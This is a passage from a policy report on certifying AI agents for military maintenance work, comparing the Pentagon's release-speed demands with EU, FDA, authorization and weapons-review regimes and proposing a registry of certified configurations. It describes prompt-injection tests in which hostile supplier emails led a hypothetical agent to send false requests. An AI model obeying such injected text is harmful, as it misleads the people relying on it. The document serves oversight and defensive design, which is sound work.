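The Pentagon wants new models much faster than any nuclear process would allow. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) directed its AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models available within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The nuclear process requires 45 days' notice before the Air Force even asks for proposals.

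The memorandum lists test, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" that officials should remove, and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. It argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also calls for systems whose components other companies can replace without help from the main contractor. This is a sensible way to avoid dependence on one supplier, but it encourages program managers to treat a new model as a spare part.

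New models arrive quickly. Within about a year, Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.5 to 5.5, with at least 4.6 and 4.7 in between. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If each of eight suppliers released a model every three months, a new one would arrive about every 11 days.

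The cost of delay depends on how long a review takes compared with the time between releases. If a new version arrives every *T* days and approval takes *R* days, an agent runs on the latest version for a fraction

(*T* − *R*)/*T*

of the time. With a release every 90 days, a 30-day review gives the squadron the latest model two-thirds of the time, and a three-day review gives it 97%. If the review takes 90 days, the squadron never has the latest model.

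The objection is also partly about safety. An old model may be easier to deceive than its successor, so a slow certification process can keep a worse agent in service. The squadron also cannot always wait, because a provider may withdraw an old version.

However, this argument is mostly about models. A supplier's release schedule is no reason to rush a decision to let the agent read outside emails or submit its own orders. The squadron can usually take a month to decide on such changes without falling behind anyone.

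### Approving a range of configurations

An approver could answer the objection by approving a range of configurations instead of just one. The certificate might allow any of three tested models and any selection from ten tools, except that the email reader, the repair records and outside messaging may never be on together. The squadron could then switch tools within the range on the same day.

Certifying changes in advance works well for tools and permissions, where a reviewer can find the dangerous combinations by examining the permissions and use a covering set to look for others. It does little to speed up the certification of new models, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A certificate that allowed "any later version" would therefore approve untested models.

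### Recertifying only on "substantial modification"

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" legally becomes a new system and needs a new assessment. According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a change qualifies if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. The provision reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* requires a new assessment even if the current user simply continues to use the modified system.

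The law's explanatory text is a little stricter. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* page counts a change if it "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Almost any new model may affect an agent's accuracy, so a strict reading would require a new assessment for nearly every model update. A looser reading would let the provider test first and seek a new assessment only if something important had changed.

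Schnurr illustrates how unclear the boundary is with a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The case is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. Schnurr suggests that they sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system (including its tools and instructions), the safeguards or human oversight, which is close to a whole-configuration view.

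If another company makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the new system and takes on the provider's obligations. This gives the company a reason to call its change minor. Air Force program managers have similar incentives, but other offices check their impact statements.

Under an earlier principle of EU product law, which Schnurr also describes, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect. This could save a lot of work. An engineer can often identify those aspects when a machine gets a new motor, but it's harder with an agent because its tools all add to the same text. Results from tests of hard limits, such as the agent's inability to submit orders, are the best candidates for reuse.

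The test has had little practical use for AI systems because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows, so it would not cover a European air force's maintenance agent.

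Deciding whether a change is substantial also requires an initial assessment to compare it with. Schnurr points out that a general-purpose assistant usually has no such assessment for a particular high-risk use. Most of the agents on GenAI.mil are probably in the same position. Someone has to record an agent's original configuration and intended use before an office can judge whether a change to it is substantial.

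### Approving a change plan in advance

The most promising answer to the objection from speed is to approve the procedure for a change before the change is developed. US medical-device law has allowed this since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device, and once the Food and Drug Administration authorizes the plan, it can make the changes described there without a new submission for each. Under the agency's guidance, a plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

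The EU has a narrower version of the same idea. If a high-risk system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. The general definition of a substantial change also excludes changes foreseen in that assessment. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how much to include in the initial assessment.

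A plan for the maintenance agent might allow the squadron to install any later version of Model M from the same supplier, with no other change. An independent laboratory would first run 3,000 planning requests, some with hostile text in the database. The new version would pass only if it never tried to contact a forbidden address and chose the wrong part no more often than the originally approved version. If it failed, the squadron would keep the old one. With 100 copies of the agent and one minute per request, the tests would take half an hour. Even with a week for people to read the failures, the squadron could meet the 30-day target.

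Like the nuclear verifiers, the laboratory should keep some of its tests secret. It should also write new requests for each version, because those written for version 4.1 might not reveal new abilities in version 5.0. The Air Force likewise expects its regression tests to improve and expand from one release to the next.

A plan can succeed for one system and still cause trouble in another. In an example from Schnurr, a hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases an update, within its approved plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system was tuned to the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it. If the supply office's agent reads the maintenance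 agent's drafts, the squadron's plan should include a test of the two together.

Sometimes the squadron will need a new model before the tests are finished, for example if a provider withdraws the old one at short notice. The squadron could then borrow the Air Force's idea of a conventional-only release. The new model could start work on the first day with permission to read the parts database and show drafts to the scheduler, but not to save orders or send messages. It would get those permissions when it passed the tests.

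## What existing approvals of software and AI agents cover

The squadron could not install its maintenance agent without approval, which the Defense Department already requires for software on its networks. Governments also certify security products, and AI developers and at least one insurer publish assessments of models or agents. These schemes differ in what they approve, which changes to it end the approval, and whether a user can look up the approval.

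### Authority to operate

An authority to operate is a senior official's decision to accept the cybersecurity risk of running a system. The Department of Defense follows its *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). The system's owner determines how sensitive its information is, then selects security controls, such as encryption or limits on who may log in, from a NIST catalog of more than 1,000. Most military systems need several hundred. An assessor checks the controls, and the authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

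*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) explains that the authorization process evaluates people, procedures and technology together, in one system and for one mission. A unit that uses the same software for a different mission needs a separate authorization. Under the U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025), even a radio that the National Security Agency has certified becomes part of a larger system's authorization, and officials reassess it there as necessary.

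On paper, the department already approves whole configurations. An authorization for the maintenance agent would cover its software, its accounts and its connection to the parts database, as well as the scheduler's procedures. But the authorization mostly concerns security, and the law behind the process emphasizes preventing data breaches. An agent with excellent encryption and access controls could still order the wrong pump every day.

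Assessors may also know little about AI. Carroll describes a hypothetical program manager who wants approval for a swarm of AI-controlled drones. The assessor has one or two weeks, has never worked with such a system, and asks for documents that make no sense for a trained model. Carroll based the study partly on the experience of program managers, contractors and authorizing officials.

An authorization usually lasts three years and assumes no major change in the system's security, according to a briefing from Carnegie Mellon University (2023). After a significant change, the owner may have to go back to the authorizing official. Carroll points out that nobody has defined "significant" precisely, so an owner with an urgent update can either install it and argue later that it was minor, or wait months for a review. If the maintenance agent's provider replaced model version 4.1 with 4.2, one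 official might call the change a routine update and another might consider the result a new system.

The Air Force sends nuclear impact statements through one center to several offices, but authorizations are much more scattered. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, whose paperwork requirements differ, and Carroll describes programs "shopping" for an official who has time to spare and makes modest demands. No public list shows what these officials have approved. Even inside the government, program offices can't search across the repositories that hold the approvals, and officials sometimes don't know that another office has already assessed a system. A squadron that received an agent from another base might struggle to find out whether anyone had authorized it.

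Some of the secrecy has a reason, since a full assessment describes a system's weaknesses. Carroll recommends publishing the officials' areas of authority and their most important controls, but not vulnerabilities or details of particular systems.

A nuclear-style review for agents would add to an approval process that can already be slow. Carroll found no official figures on how long approval takes. In a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some took up to 36 months, and more than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to a website. A former intelligence officer quoted in Carroll's study "firmly believed" that civilians had died because of software whose fixes were waiting for authorization. This is one person's belief, but it shows why commanders may see slow approval as dangerous in itself.

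### Continuous authorization

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, complained that an authorization is a snapshot of software that changes with every patch. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a replacement process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases. Its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring and testing based on real threats, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The following year, Arrington's successor, Kirsten Davies, told a conference that the department was still overhauling the old process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

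The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that Davies signed in August and that took effect on September 8, goes further. It directs the armed services to use continuous authorization, in which an official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release new versions without a new decision on each. This resembles the approved change plans for medical devices, but with an emphasis on security.

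All software on the department's networks must now have machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build process, and its security. If a software platform supplies this evidence in the standard form, authorizing officials are supposed to accept it instead of repeating the assessment. That would remove much of the duplication Carroll describes, but the instruction took effect only weeks after Carroll's study, and it's too early to know whether officials will comply.

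An agent's behavior could change while all the evidence remained in order. For example, a hostile command in a supplier's email could change what the agent does without altering its components or the process that built them. The instruction also requires a record of AI models and versions, but only those a team used "to generate or test software". That record would name the model that helped write the parts lookup tool, but might omit Model M, which runs the agent.

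Another clause comes closer to approving behavior. It requires the organization responsible for each "AI-enabled capability" to assess the risks of the particular use, set measurable benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring them afterwards. For the maintenance agent, one benchmark could be how often it chose the right pump. But the organization that wants the agent would set the benchmark and decide whether the agent had met it. The Department of War requires periodic independent tests, but they concern resistance to cyberattack. The clause also has no rule about which changes require a new verification before the agent is used again.

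The department advises engineers to build systems from modules that teams can develop and deploy independently. Nuclear certification takes the opposite approach, and under the Air Force's software manual, nuclear critical components cannot be certified separately. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes. The modular approach suits most software because engineers can repair it the day after it fails.

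The instruction is clearer about responsibility. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and that a person must approve AI-written changes to security- or safety-critical functions. If the maintenance agent wrote itself a script to convert part numbers, the team that used the script in its software would be accountable for it.

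In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also ordered the department to form a team for AI model assessment and oversight and to have a standard framework ready by June 2027. A common framework would help officials compare results from different offices. If it focuses on models, as the team's name suggests, it won't establish how a model behaves with a particular squadron's tools.

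### Agents that staff build themselves

The department's software procedures cover "low/no-code platforms", on which people make software with little or no programming. Agent Designer fits that description, so the procedures probably apply to the agents that Pentagon personnel have built with it. It is less clear whether each agent counts as a separate AI-enabled capability with its own benchmarks. Users can share their agents with colleagues immediately, which leaves little opportunity to approve the agents first.

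More likely, most of these agents rely on the authorization of the platform they run on, which is legitimate. Carroll reports that an approved platform can satisfy more than 80% of the controls required for an application designed to run on it, leaving the application's owner to deal with the rest.

However, those 80 would include the ones specific to the application, such as which records it may open. When an official authorizes a platform, most of the agents that will run on it don't exist yet. The official can limit what any agent on the platform may access, but can't judge whether a particular agent needs both supplier emails and repair records. The platform's limits may be enough for an agent that only drafts award nominations.

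### Retesting autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original in 2012, reproduces the current version with notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded. They consider the weapon together with its intended use. Before fielding, they must verify that the controls, training and tactics let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and that someone will watch for changes in the environment, the data and how units use the weapon.

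The rule on modifications is the most useful part for AI agents. An approved weapon needs a new review if it differs substantially from the approved version in any of five respects, so that it falls outside what the officials approved:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that an adversary will probably use

The last item is unusual because an opponent's new tactic could matter even if the weapon's software stayed the same. A similar rule would suit the maintenance agent. If attackers discovered a new kind of prompt injection that worked well against its model, the old test results would no longer be reassuring, even though no file had changed.

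Smaller changes require retesting. After a weapon's first operational test, engineers must check that any further change has not weakened its critical safety features. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change to the "state transition matrix", a table of the ways a system can move between states, may require a new operational test of the whole system. A simple defensive gun might have four states: off, standby, tracking and firing. Its table would have 16 entries, and the one for moving straight from standby to firing would normally be "no". Changing that one entry to "yes" would let the gun fire without first tracking a target.

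A language model has no such table, because almost any new text can change what it does next, but the scaffold around it could have one. The maintenance agent might move from reading to drafting to waiting for approval, and the squadron could require a full retest if anyone let it skip the wait for approval.

The directive would not apply to the maintenance agent because it excludes systems that are not weapons. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so an agent that attacked computer networks would not need senior review under the directive, though other rules might apply. A weapon system that finds and ranks possible targets counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses among them, so it does not need that review either. People still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

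The policy has weaknesses as a model for certification. It does not create a public list of approved weapons, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Scharre also notes that testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, whereas the 2012 version said testing had to "ensure" this. The newer wording is softer but probably more accurate about what tests can show.

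### Security products certified only as configured

The closest civil precedents come from computer security. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems and firewalls. The developer writes a "security target", which states the exact version of the product, the security functions it is supposed to perform and the assumptions about its surroundings. A laboratory then tests the product with particular settings, known as the evaluated configuration, and a national authority issues a certificate. Anyone can look up certified products online.

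Administrators can reproduce the evaluated configuration by following an installation manual. If they switch on a feature that the evaluation excluded, such as an old method of remote access, the certification doesn't cover the configuration they are running. They may have a good reason for the change, but they may not notice that they have left the certified configuration, because the product keeps working.

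Patches cause a worse problem, because keeping a system secure can mean leaving its certified configuration. In October 2002, Microsoft received a certificate for Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one additional fix. The following July, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw, which the Blaster worm began exploiting in August. The certified version was vulnerable to the worm, and administrators who installed the patch no longer had that version.

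Common Criteria has a procedure for changes to a certified product that resembles the Air Force's. The developer describes the change in an impact analysis. If the certification authority agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate without a new evaluation, while a major change requires one. This works tolerably for a firewall with a few releases a year, but not when an administrator needs a patch the same day.

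The assumptions in a security target matter as much as the settings. The requirements that Windows 2000 met assumed a well-managed group of users who were not hostile. A company that put the system on the open internet could have had every setting right and still been outside the conditions of the evaluation. Similarly, a certificate for the maintenance agent might assume that only base personnel can write to the parts database. Opening the remarks field to suppliers would break that assumption even though the agent itself had not changed.

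NIST and Canada's cybersecurity center validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs a product's encryption. Each certificate lists the module's version and the environments in which a laboratory tested it, and it often applies only when the module runs in its approved mode. An owner can sometimes move a software module to another operating system, but NIST does not vouch for how it works there. A public list shows whether each certificate is active, historical or revoked.

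US federal agencies must use validated modules when they rely on encryption to protect sensitive information. NIST treats encryption by an unvalidated module as no protection. If a developer fixes a flaw in a validated module, the corrected version is formally unvalidated until NIST accepts it. NIST offers a quicker route for security fixes, but until the fix is accepted, an agency may still have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a corrected version that isn't validated.

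These schemes show that a public authority can define a configuration exactly and publish the result. The drawback of exactness is that even a patch can take a product out of its approved configuration, and this problem would be worse for agents. A firewall's owner decides when to install a patch, but an agent that uses a hosted model may leave its approved configuration overnight because the provider changed something.

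### System cards and government guidance

AI developers publish system cards with many of their new models. A system card describes what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and which safeguards the developer added. Good ones contain a lot of evidence that an approver could use, including tests of the model working as an agent. But a system card is a developer's report on its own product, and no authority grants or withdraws it.

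Despite the name, most system cards describe a model, not the system that a customer builds around it. One exception is OpenAI's 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, a product that could use a web browser, run code and connect to a user's other accounts. The product's safety tests therefore covered much more than a model answering questions, but the card could not cover every combination of accounts that users might connect. Similarly, no system card will include the squadron's permissions unless the squadron writes one.

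NIST has begun to adapt its security controls for AI. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which select and adjust controls from its catalog for a particular kind of system. It planned one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents working together. An overlay could help the assessor in Carroll's story, who had no suitable list of questions. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for agents.

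The cybersecurity agencies of the United States and allied governments have also published guidance on agents. This guidance may improve many deployments, since limiting an agent's permissions makes an office safer with or without a certificate. However, the guidance is advice and does not approve any particular agent.

### Commercial certificates

Some private companies certify agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes a standard, AIUC-1, which covers security, safety, reliability and other subjects. According to the company, a certificate lasts a year and requires new technical tests at least every quarter. These tests are much more frequent than the renewal of a three-year authorization, but with quarterly tests, a change that happened at a random time would still go untested for about six weeks on average.

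The company also sells insurance for agents, so its interests are mixed. It benefits if more vendors decide they need a certificate, and the vendors who pay for certification want to pass. But it also loses money if the agents it insures often cause damage, which gives it a reason to test carefully that an ordinary auditor lacks. The best evidence of which interest prevails would be a comparison of how often certified agents and similar uncertified ones fail.

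A vendor's certificate covers the product the vendor sells. If the squadron bought a certified maintenance agent and then connected it to supplier emails, the scheduler would learn little about the result from the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that AI companies often mention in their marketing, is further removed from the agent because it covers how an organization manages its AI work. A company can meet it without anyone having tested a particular agent.

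### The remaining gap

| Approval | What it covers | What ends it | Public list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to operate | A whole system in one mission, mainly for security | Expiry, or a "significant" change if the official requires a new review | No |
| Continuous authorization | A team's way of building, testing and monitoring software | An official's decision that the evidence is no longer good enough | No, though the department keeps a catalog of approved platforms |
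| Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon and its intended use | A substantial change in any of five respects | No |
| Common Criteria | One version of a product in its evaluated configuration | Expiry, or a change that the authority has not accepted | Yes |
| Cryptographic validation | One version of a module in stated environments | Expiry, revocation or a change to the module | Yes |
| System card | Mostly a model | Nothing, since it is not an approval | The cards themselves are public |
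| AIUC-1 | A vendor's agent | Expiry or failure to keep up the tests | No official one |

No official body has publicly adopted the nuclear model for AI agents. The authority to operate is closest in scope because it covers the whole system in its actual use, but it mainly concerns security. Directive 3000.09 also covers behavior and intended use, but only for weapons. Common Criteria and cryptographic validation define configurations most exactly, but they cover products or modules that would be only parts of an agent.

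An office therefore can't get an official approval that lists an agent's model version, scaffold, tools and permissions, is based on independent tests of how they behave together, and expires when one of them changes in a specified way. Even if the maintenance agent passed every check that now applies to it, the scheduler couldn't look up whether version 4.2 of the model may be used with the email reader switched on.

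## What a certified-configuration list for agents would contain

An official list would have to describe whole agents to answer the scheduler's question about version 4.2 and the email reader. Agents have no equivalent of the nuclear compatibility statement, so the details would have to go in the list itself or in records linked to it.

### The fields of an entry

An entry could have 14 fields. All but one have a counterpart in nuclear certification, though some of the counterparts are loose.

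| Field | Nuclear counterpart | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Part number and software identification number | The provider moves the model's name to a new version |
| Serving system | The processor and compiler behind the certified software | The same weights plan differently in a new inference engine |
| Scaffold and instructions | The flight software release in an aircraft's approval letter | Someone deletes the instruction to look for substitute parts |
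| Tools | Bomb racks and other equipment that connects to the weapon | A supplier rewrites a tool's description |
| Permissions and credentials | The traced path of each critical signal | The agent's account gains the power to submit orders |
| Data sources and memory | Limits on what critical software may accept as input | Outsiders start writing in the remarks field |
| Permitted uses and networks | Weapon system safety rules | The squadron uses the agent for medical evacuation aircraft |
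| Other agents | Sandia's drawing of compatible aircraft and bombs | The supply office's agent passes on a harmful instruction |
| Operators | A unit's training and first inspection | A scheduler approves drafts without reading them |
| Evidence | Test reports and the completed certification plan | The approval rests on tests of an older version |
| Restrictions | Restrictions on a type or a serial number | A known weakness never reaches the people who use the agent |
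| Status | "Design" or "Nuclear" | An office uses an agent that has passed only laboratory tests |
| Expiry | None | Old test results still count after attackers find a new method |
| Certifying authority | The commander who signs the certification summary | An office approves its own agent |

For the model field, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a SHA-256 hash of the weights for open models and a provider-issued certificate for closed ones. The certificate ties the model's name to a fixed version of the provider's service. It is weaker evidence than a hash because the provider is vouching for itself, but it makes the provider responsible for a specific promise.

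*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that the inputs a tool accepts also affect what the agent does, so the entry should list them alongside hashes of each tool's code and description. It should also mark the risky inputs, which for the message sender means the recipient's address.

Listing permissions for each tool is safer than listing them for the agent as a whole. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that investigates intruders in a cloud system and runs each tool under its own restricted role. If hostile text leads the agent to call the wrong tool, the call still cannot do anything outside that tool's role. The maintenance agent's parts lookup could use an account that can only read the database, and its message sender could use one with no database access.

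The entry should also show what enforces each permission. *AgentBound* (2025) notes that the Model Context Protocol defines messages and roles but, unlike Android, does not enforce permissions. According to the protocol's documentation, quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a tool server on a user's computer runs with that user's permissions. An entry that listed such a tool as "read only" would be wrong if the user could also delete files.

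The operators field would need stricter rules than its nuclear counterpart. The Department of the Air Force gives people up to 180 days after assignment to complete their first training in the nuclear certification process. An agent's model could change twice in that time, so schedulers should train before they first use the agent. The field could also limit how many drafts a scheduler reviews in a day, because the agent's safety depends partly on careful review.

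Nuclear certification has no fixed end date, but agents need one because the evidence about them ages faster, even when nobody has changed them.

### Two sample entries

The first entry, number 017-A, covers the maintenance agent as the squadron uses it now. All the details are invented. The entry would also carry a fingerprint of the whole configuration, so software can match it to a running agent.

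| Field | Entry 017-A |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version 4.1, 16-bit weights, with the provider's certificate for this fixed version |
| Serving system | Inference engine E, release 3.2, on the provider's government servers |
| Scaffold and instructions | Scaffold S, release 2.3, with a limit of 20 steps per request; hash of the standing instructions on file |
| Tools | Parts lookup 1.4, order drafter 2.0, message sender 1.1; hashes of their code and descriptions on file |
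| Permissions and credentials | Lookup: read the parts database. Drafter: create and edit draft orders, but not submit them. Sender: write to one fixed address in the squadron and one in the base supply office |
| Data sources and memory | The parts database, in which only base personnel can write; notes on open repair jobs, which the scaffold deletes after 30 days |
| Permitted uses and networks | Planning maintenance for transport aircraft, except those assigned to medical evacuation; one unclassified network |
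| Other agents | None may write to this agent |
| Operators | Schedulers who have passed the agent course; at most 40 drafts per scheduler per day |
| Evidence | Independent laboratory, October 2026: 3,000 planning requests, of which 600 had hostile text in the database. Wrong part in 9 requests. No attempt to write to a forbidden address. Not tested: two schedulers using the agent at once |
| Restrictions | A second person must review any order above $10,000 |
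| Status | Certified from November 2, 2026 |
| Expiry | November 1, 2027, or after 20 changes, whichever comes first |
| Certifying authority | A certification office outside the squadron and its command |

The evidence field gives the number of hostile requests separately because a reader who saw only "3,000 requests" might overestimate the agent's resistance to attack. With no failures in 600 tests, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that attacks of this kind succeed less than about once in 200 attempts. The field also lists what nobody has tested, such as how the agent behaves alongside a second scheduler, so a squadron that adds one has a reason to be cautious.

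The second entry, 017-B, adds a tool that reads emails from suppliers. These are the fields that differ.

| Field | Entry 017-B |
|---|---|
| Tools | The same three tools, and supplier email reader 1.0 |
| Permissions and credentials | Also: read one supplier mailbox |
| Data sources and memory | Also: supplier emails, which anyone outside the base can send |
| Evidence | Independent laboratory, November 2026: 3,000 planning requests, of which 1,000 included a hostile email. In 4 of these, the agent followed the email and tried to send the supply office a false request |
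| Restrictions | Training only, with a copy of the database; a scheduler must approve every message |
| Status | Design from December 1, 2026 |
| Expiry | March 1, 2027 |

The squadron added one tool, but seven of the 14 fields changed. As in the nuclear list, "Design" means the agent has not finished operational certification, so a scheduler who looked up both entries would see that only 017-A is available for real work.

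Neither entry permits version 4.2 of the model. If the squadron had an approved change plan, the office could add that version to 017-A once it passed the plan's tests.

### Listing items or combinations

An approver could instead copy the nuclear arrangement, which lists separately approved items in one document and the permitted pairings in another. The office with 18,432 possible configurations would then need only 18 rows in its list of items, one for each model, scaffold, permission level and tool.

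The difference would be much smaller in practice, because unused configurations don't need entries. A list of combinations grows with the number of approved designs, and one entry can cover many configurations. The certificate that allowed three models and any selection from ten tools, but never the email reader, repair records and outside messaging together, would cover 2,688 configurations.

A statement of permitted pairings can't express that exception, because any two of those three are acceptable together. An office that checked every pair could still build the agent that leaked the list of grounded aircraft. The approver could add forbidden triples, but ten tools form 120 triples and 210 groups of four, and someone would have to consider them all. Pairings work better for nuclear weapons because each one matches an aircraft with a bomb, and the compatibility statement already defines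 the aircraft as a whole.

A list of combinations is also easier to check than a list of items and pairings. The maintenance agent has six main parts: the model, the inference engine, the scaffold and three tools. With a list of items and pairings, a person would have to check 21 rows, covering 6 items and 15 pairs. If the person had a 1% chance of misreading each row, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 19%. With a list of combinations, the person would compare one fingerprint with one entry.

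However, a list of combinations is harder to correct than a list of items, in which a clerk could suspend a faulty item by changing one row. Suppose 300 combinations include the same parts lookup tool, and an engineer finds a serious fault in it. If the clerk had to suspend those entries by hand and had a 1% chance of missing each one, there would be a 95% chance that at least one faulty agent stayed certified.

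The best design therefore seems to be one entry for each approved combination or range, with links to a shared record for each part. When someone suspends a part's record, the database suspends every entry that uses that part. But the database must not treat a combination as approved just because all its parts are in good standing.

The list would need another level of record for near-copies of an agent. If a hundred squadrons used agent 017-A, each copy would have its own addresses and accounts. The office could keep one full entry for the design and a short registration for each copy, listing its owner, its addresses and any restriction that applied only to it. The Air Force similarly restricts one loading truck by serial number without changing the entry for the type.

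### Existing formats for describing software and agents

Much of an entry could use formats that software companies already use. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a program's components. If researchers find a flaw in a component, its owner can search these inventories for every product that contains it. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, sets out a common baseline for these inventories. Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

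The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed such additions. Its voluntary guidelines have 50 elements in seven groups. The elements include the model's version and hash, the flow of data between components, and the system's intended application. If the inventory's author can't obtain the model file, the guidelines call for marking the hash as unknown, which is better than leaving it blank. The group considered making the system's level of autonomy a separate element but decided against it. The guidelines also have no dedicated elements for the permissions of each tool, restrictions on use, or approval status.

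CycloneDX and SPDX are widely used formats for these inventories. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, which covers software, hardware, services and machine learning models. According to OWASP CycloneDX, the format has also supported attestations since 2024, so a file can include a signed claim that a product meets a standard. Attestations could hold much of the information in the evidence field.

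The next version should come much closer to what an agent list needs. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* describes a format that separates an agent's observed behavior from its declared behavior, which includes what the agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval. A file can contain conflicting claims from a supplier and an independent auditor, each under its author's name. This would suit certification well, since the laboratory may disagree with the supplier. The project planned to release version 2.0 in the fall of 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.

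SPDX 3.0 can describe AI models and datasets. OWASP's draft *AgBOM with CycloneDX* extends CycloneDX to agents, and the group is still working out a similar extension for SPDX.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) is the most complete proposal for agents. Its format links to existing inventories and adds an agent's tools, permissions, memory, approval steps, logs and links to other agents. In a comparison on 16 features, it scored 14, ordinary software inventories scored 1, and two kinds of AI inventory scored 1.5 and 2. This result is less impressive than it looks, because Dutta and Moharir chose the features, and most of them are things their format was designed to record. But the comparison does show how little the older formats record about what an agent may do.

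In a second test, Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents and made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as removing an approval step or adding a tool. Their program found every change and classified it correctly. The program is useful for sorting changes before a review, but the test was fairly easy because each change was to a field that the program reads. It would miss a new permission that nobody had declared. They acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations and do not present it as a safety certificate.

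Agent cards have a different purpose. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent publishes a card so that other agents can find it and give it work. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields, which include the agent's name, provider, version, skills, address and how to log in. They do not include the model, tools, permissions or any approval. The omission is deliberate because, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so its users do not learn its tools, memory, model or plan. A squadron could use the card to contact the supply office's agent, but would need other information to decide whether to trust it.

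The closest thing to a public register of agents is a research project, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which describes 30 widely used products in 45 fields each. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Gaps were much more common in the safety fields, where 135 of 240 had none, and only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The researchers sent their drafts to the companies and received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

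The index describes products, not configurations. Its sample entry is for Claude Code, which the researchers chose because it was well documented, and the entry lists the model as "Any Claude model". That is accurate because users can choose the model, but Claude Code's test results varied greatly with that choice. For platforms on which users build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues described the most capable agent that a user could readily make. This helps someone comparing products, but an office could not use it to check its own agent.

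| Format | What it describes | What a certified-configuration list would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| G7 elements for AI | A system's components, data and security | Permissions for each tool, operators, restrictions, status, expiry |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | Software, hardware, services and models | Permissions and approval steps for agents, operators, status |
| CycloneDX 2.0, as announced | The same, with an agent's declared and observed behavior | Operators, restrictions and certification status |
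| SPDX 3.0 | Software, AI models and datasets | Agent components and everything about approval |
| AgentRiskBOM | An agent's tools, authority, memory and logs | Operators, restrictions, status, expiry |
| A2A agent card | How to contact an agent and what it offers | Model, tools, permissions, evidence, status, expiry |
| AI Agent Index | Commercial products | Exact versions, local permissions, operators, status, expiry |

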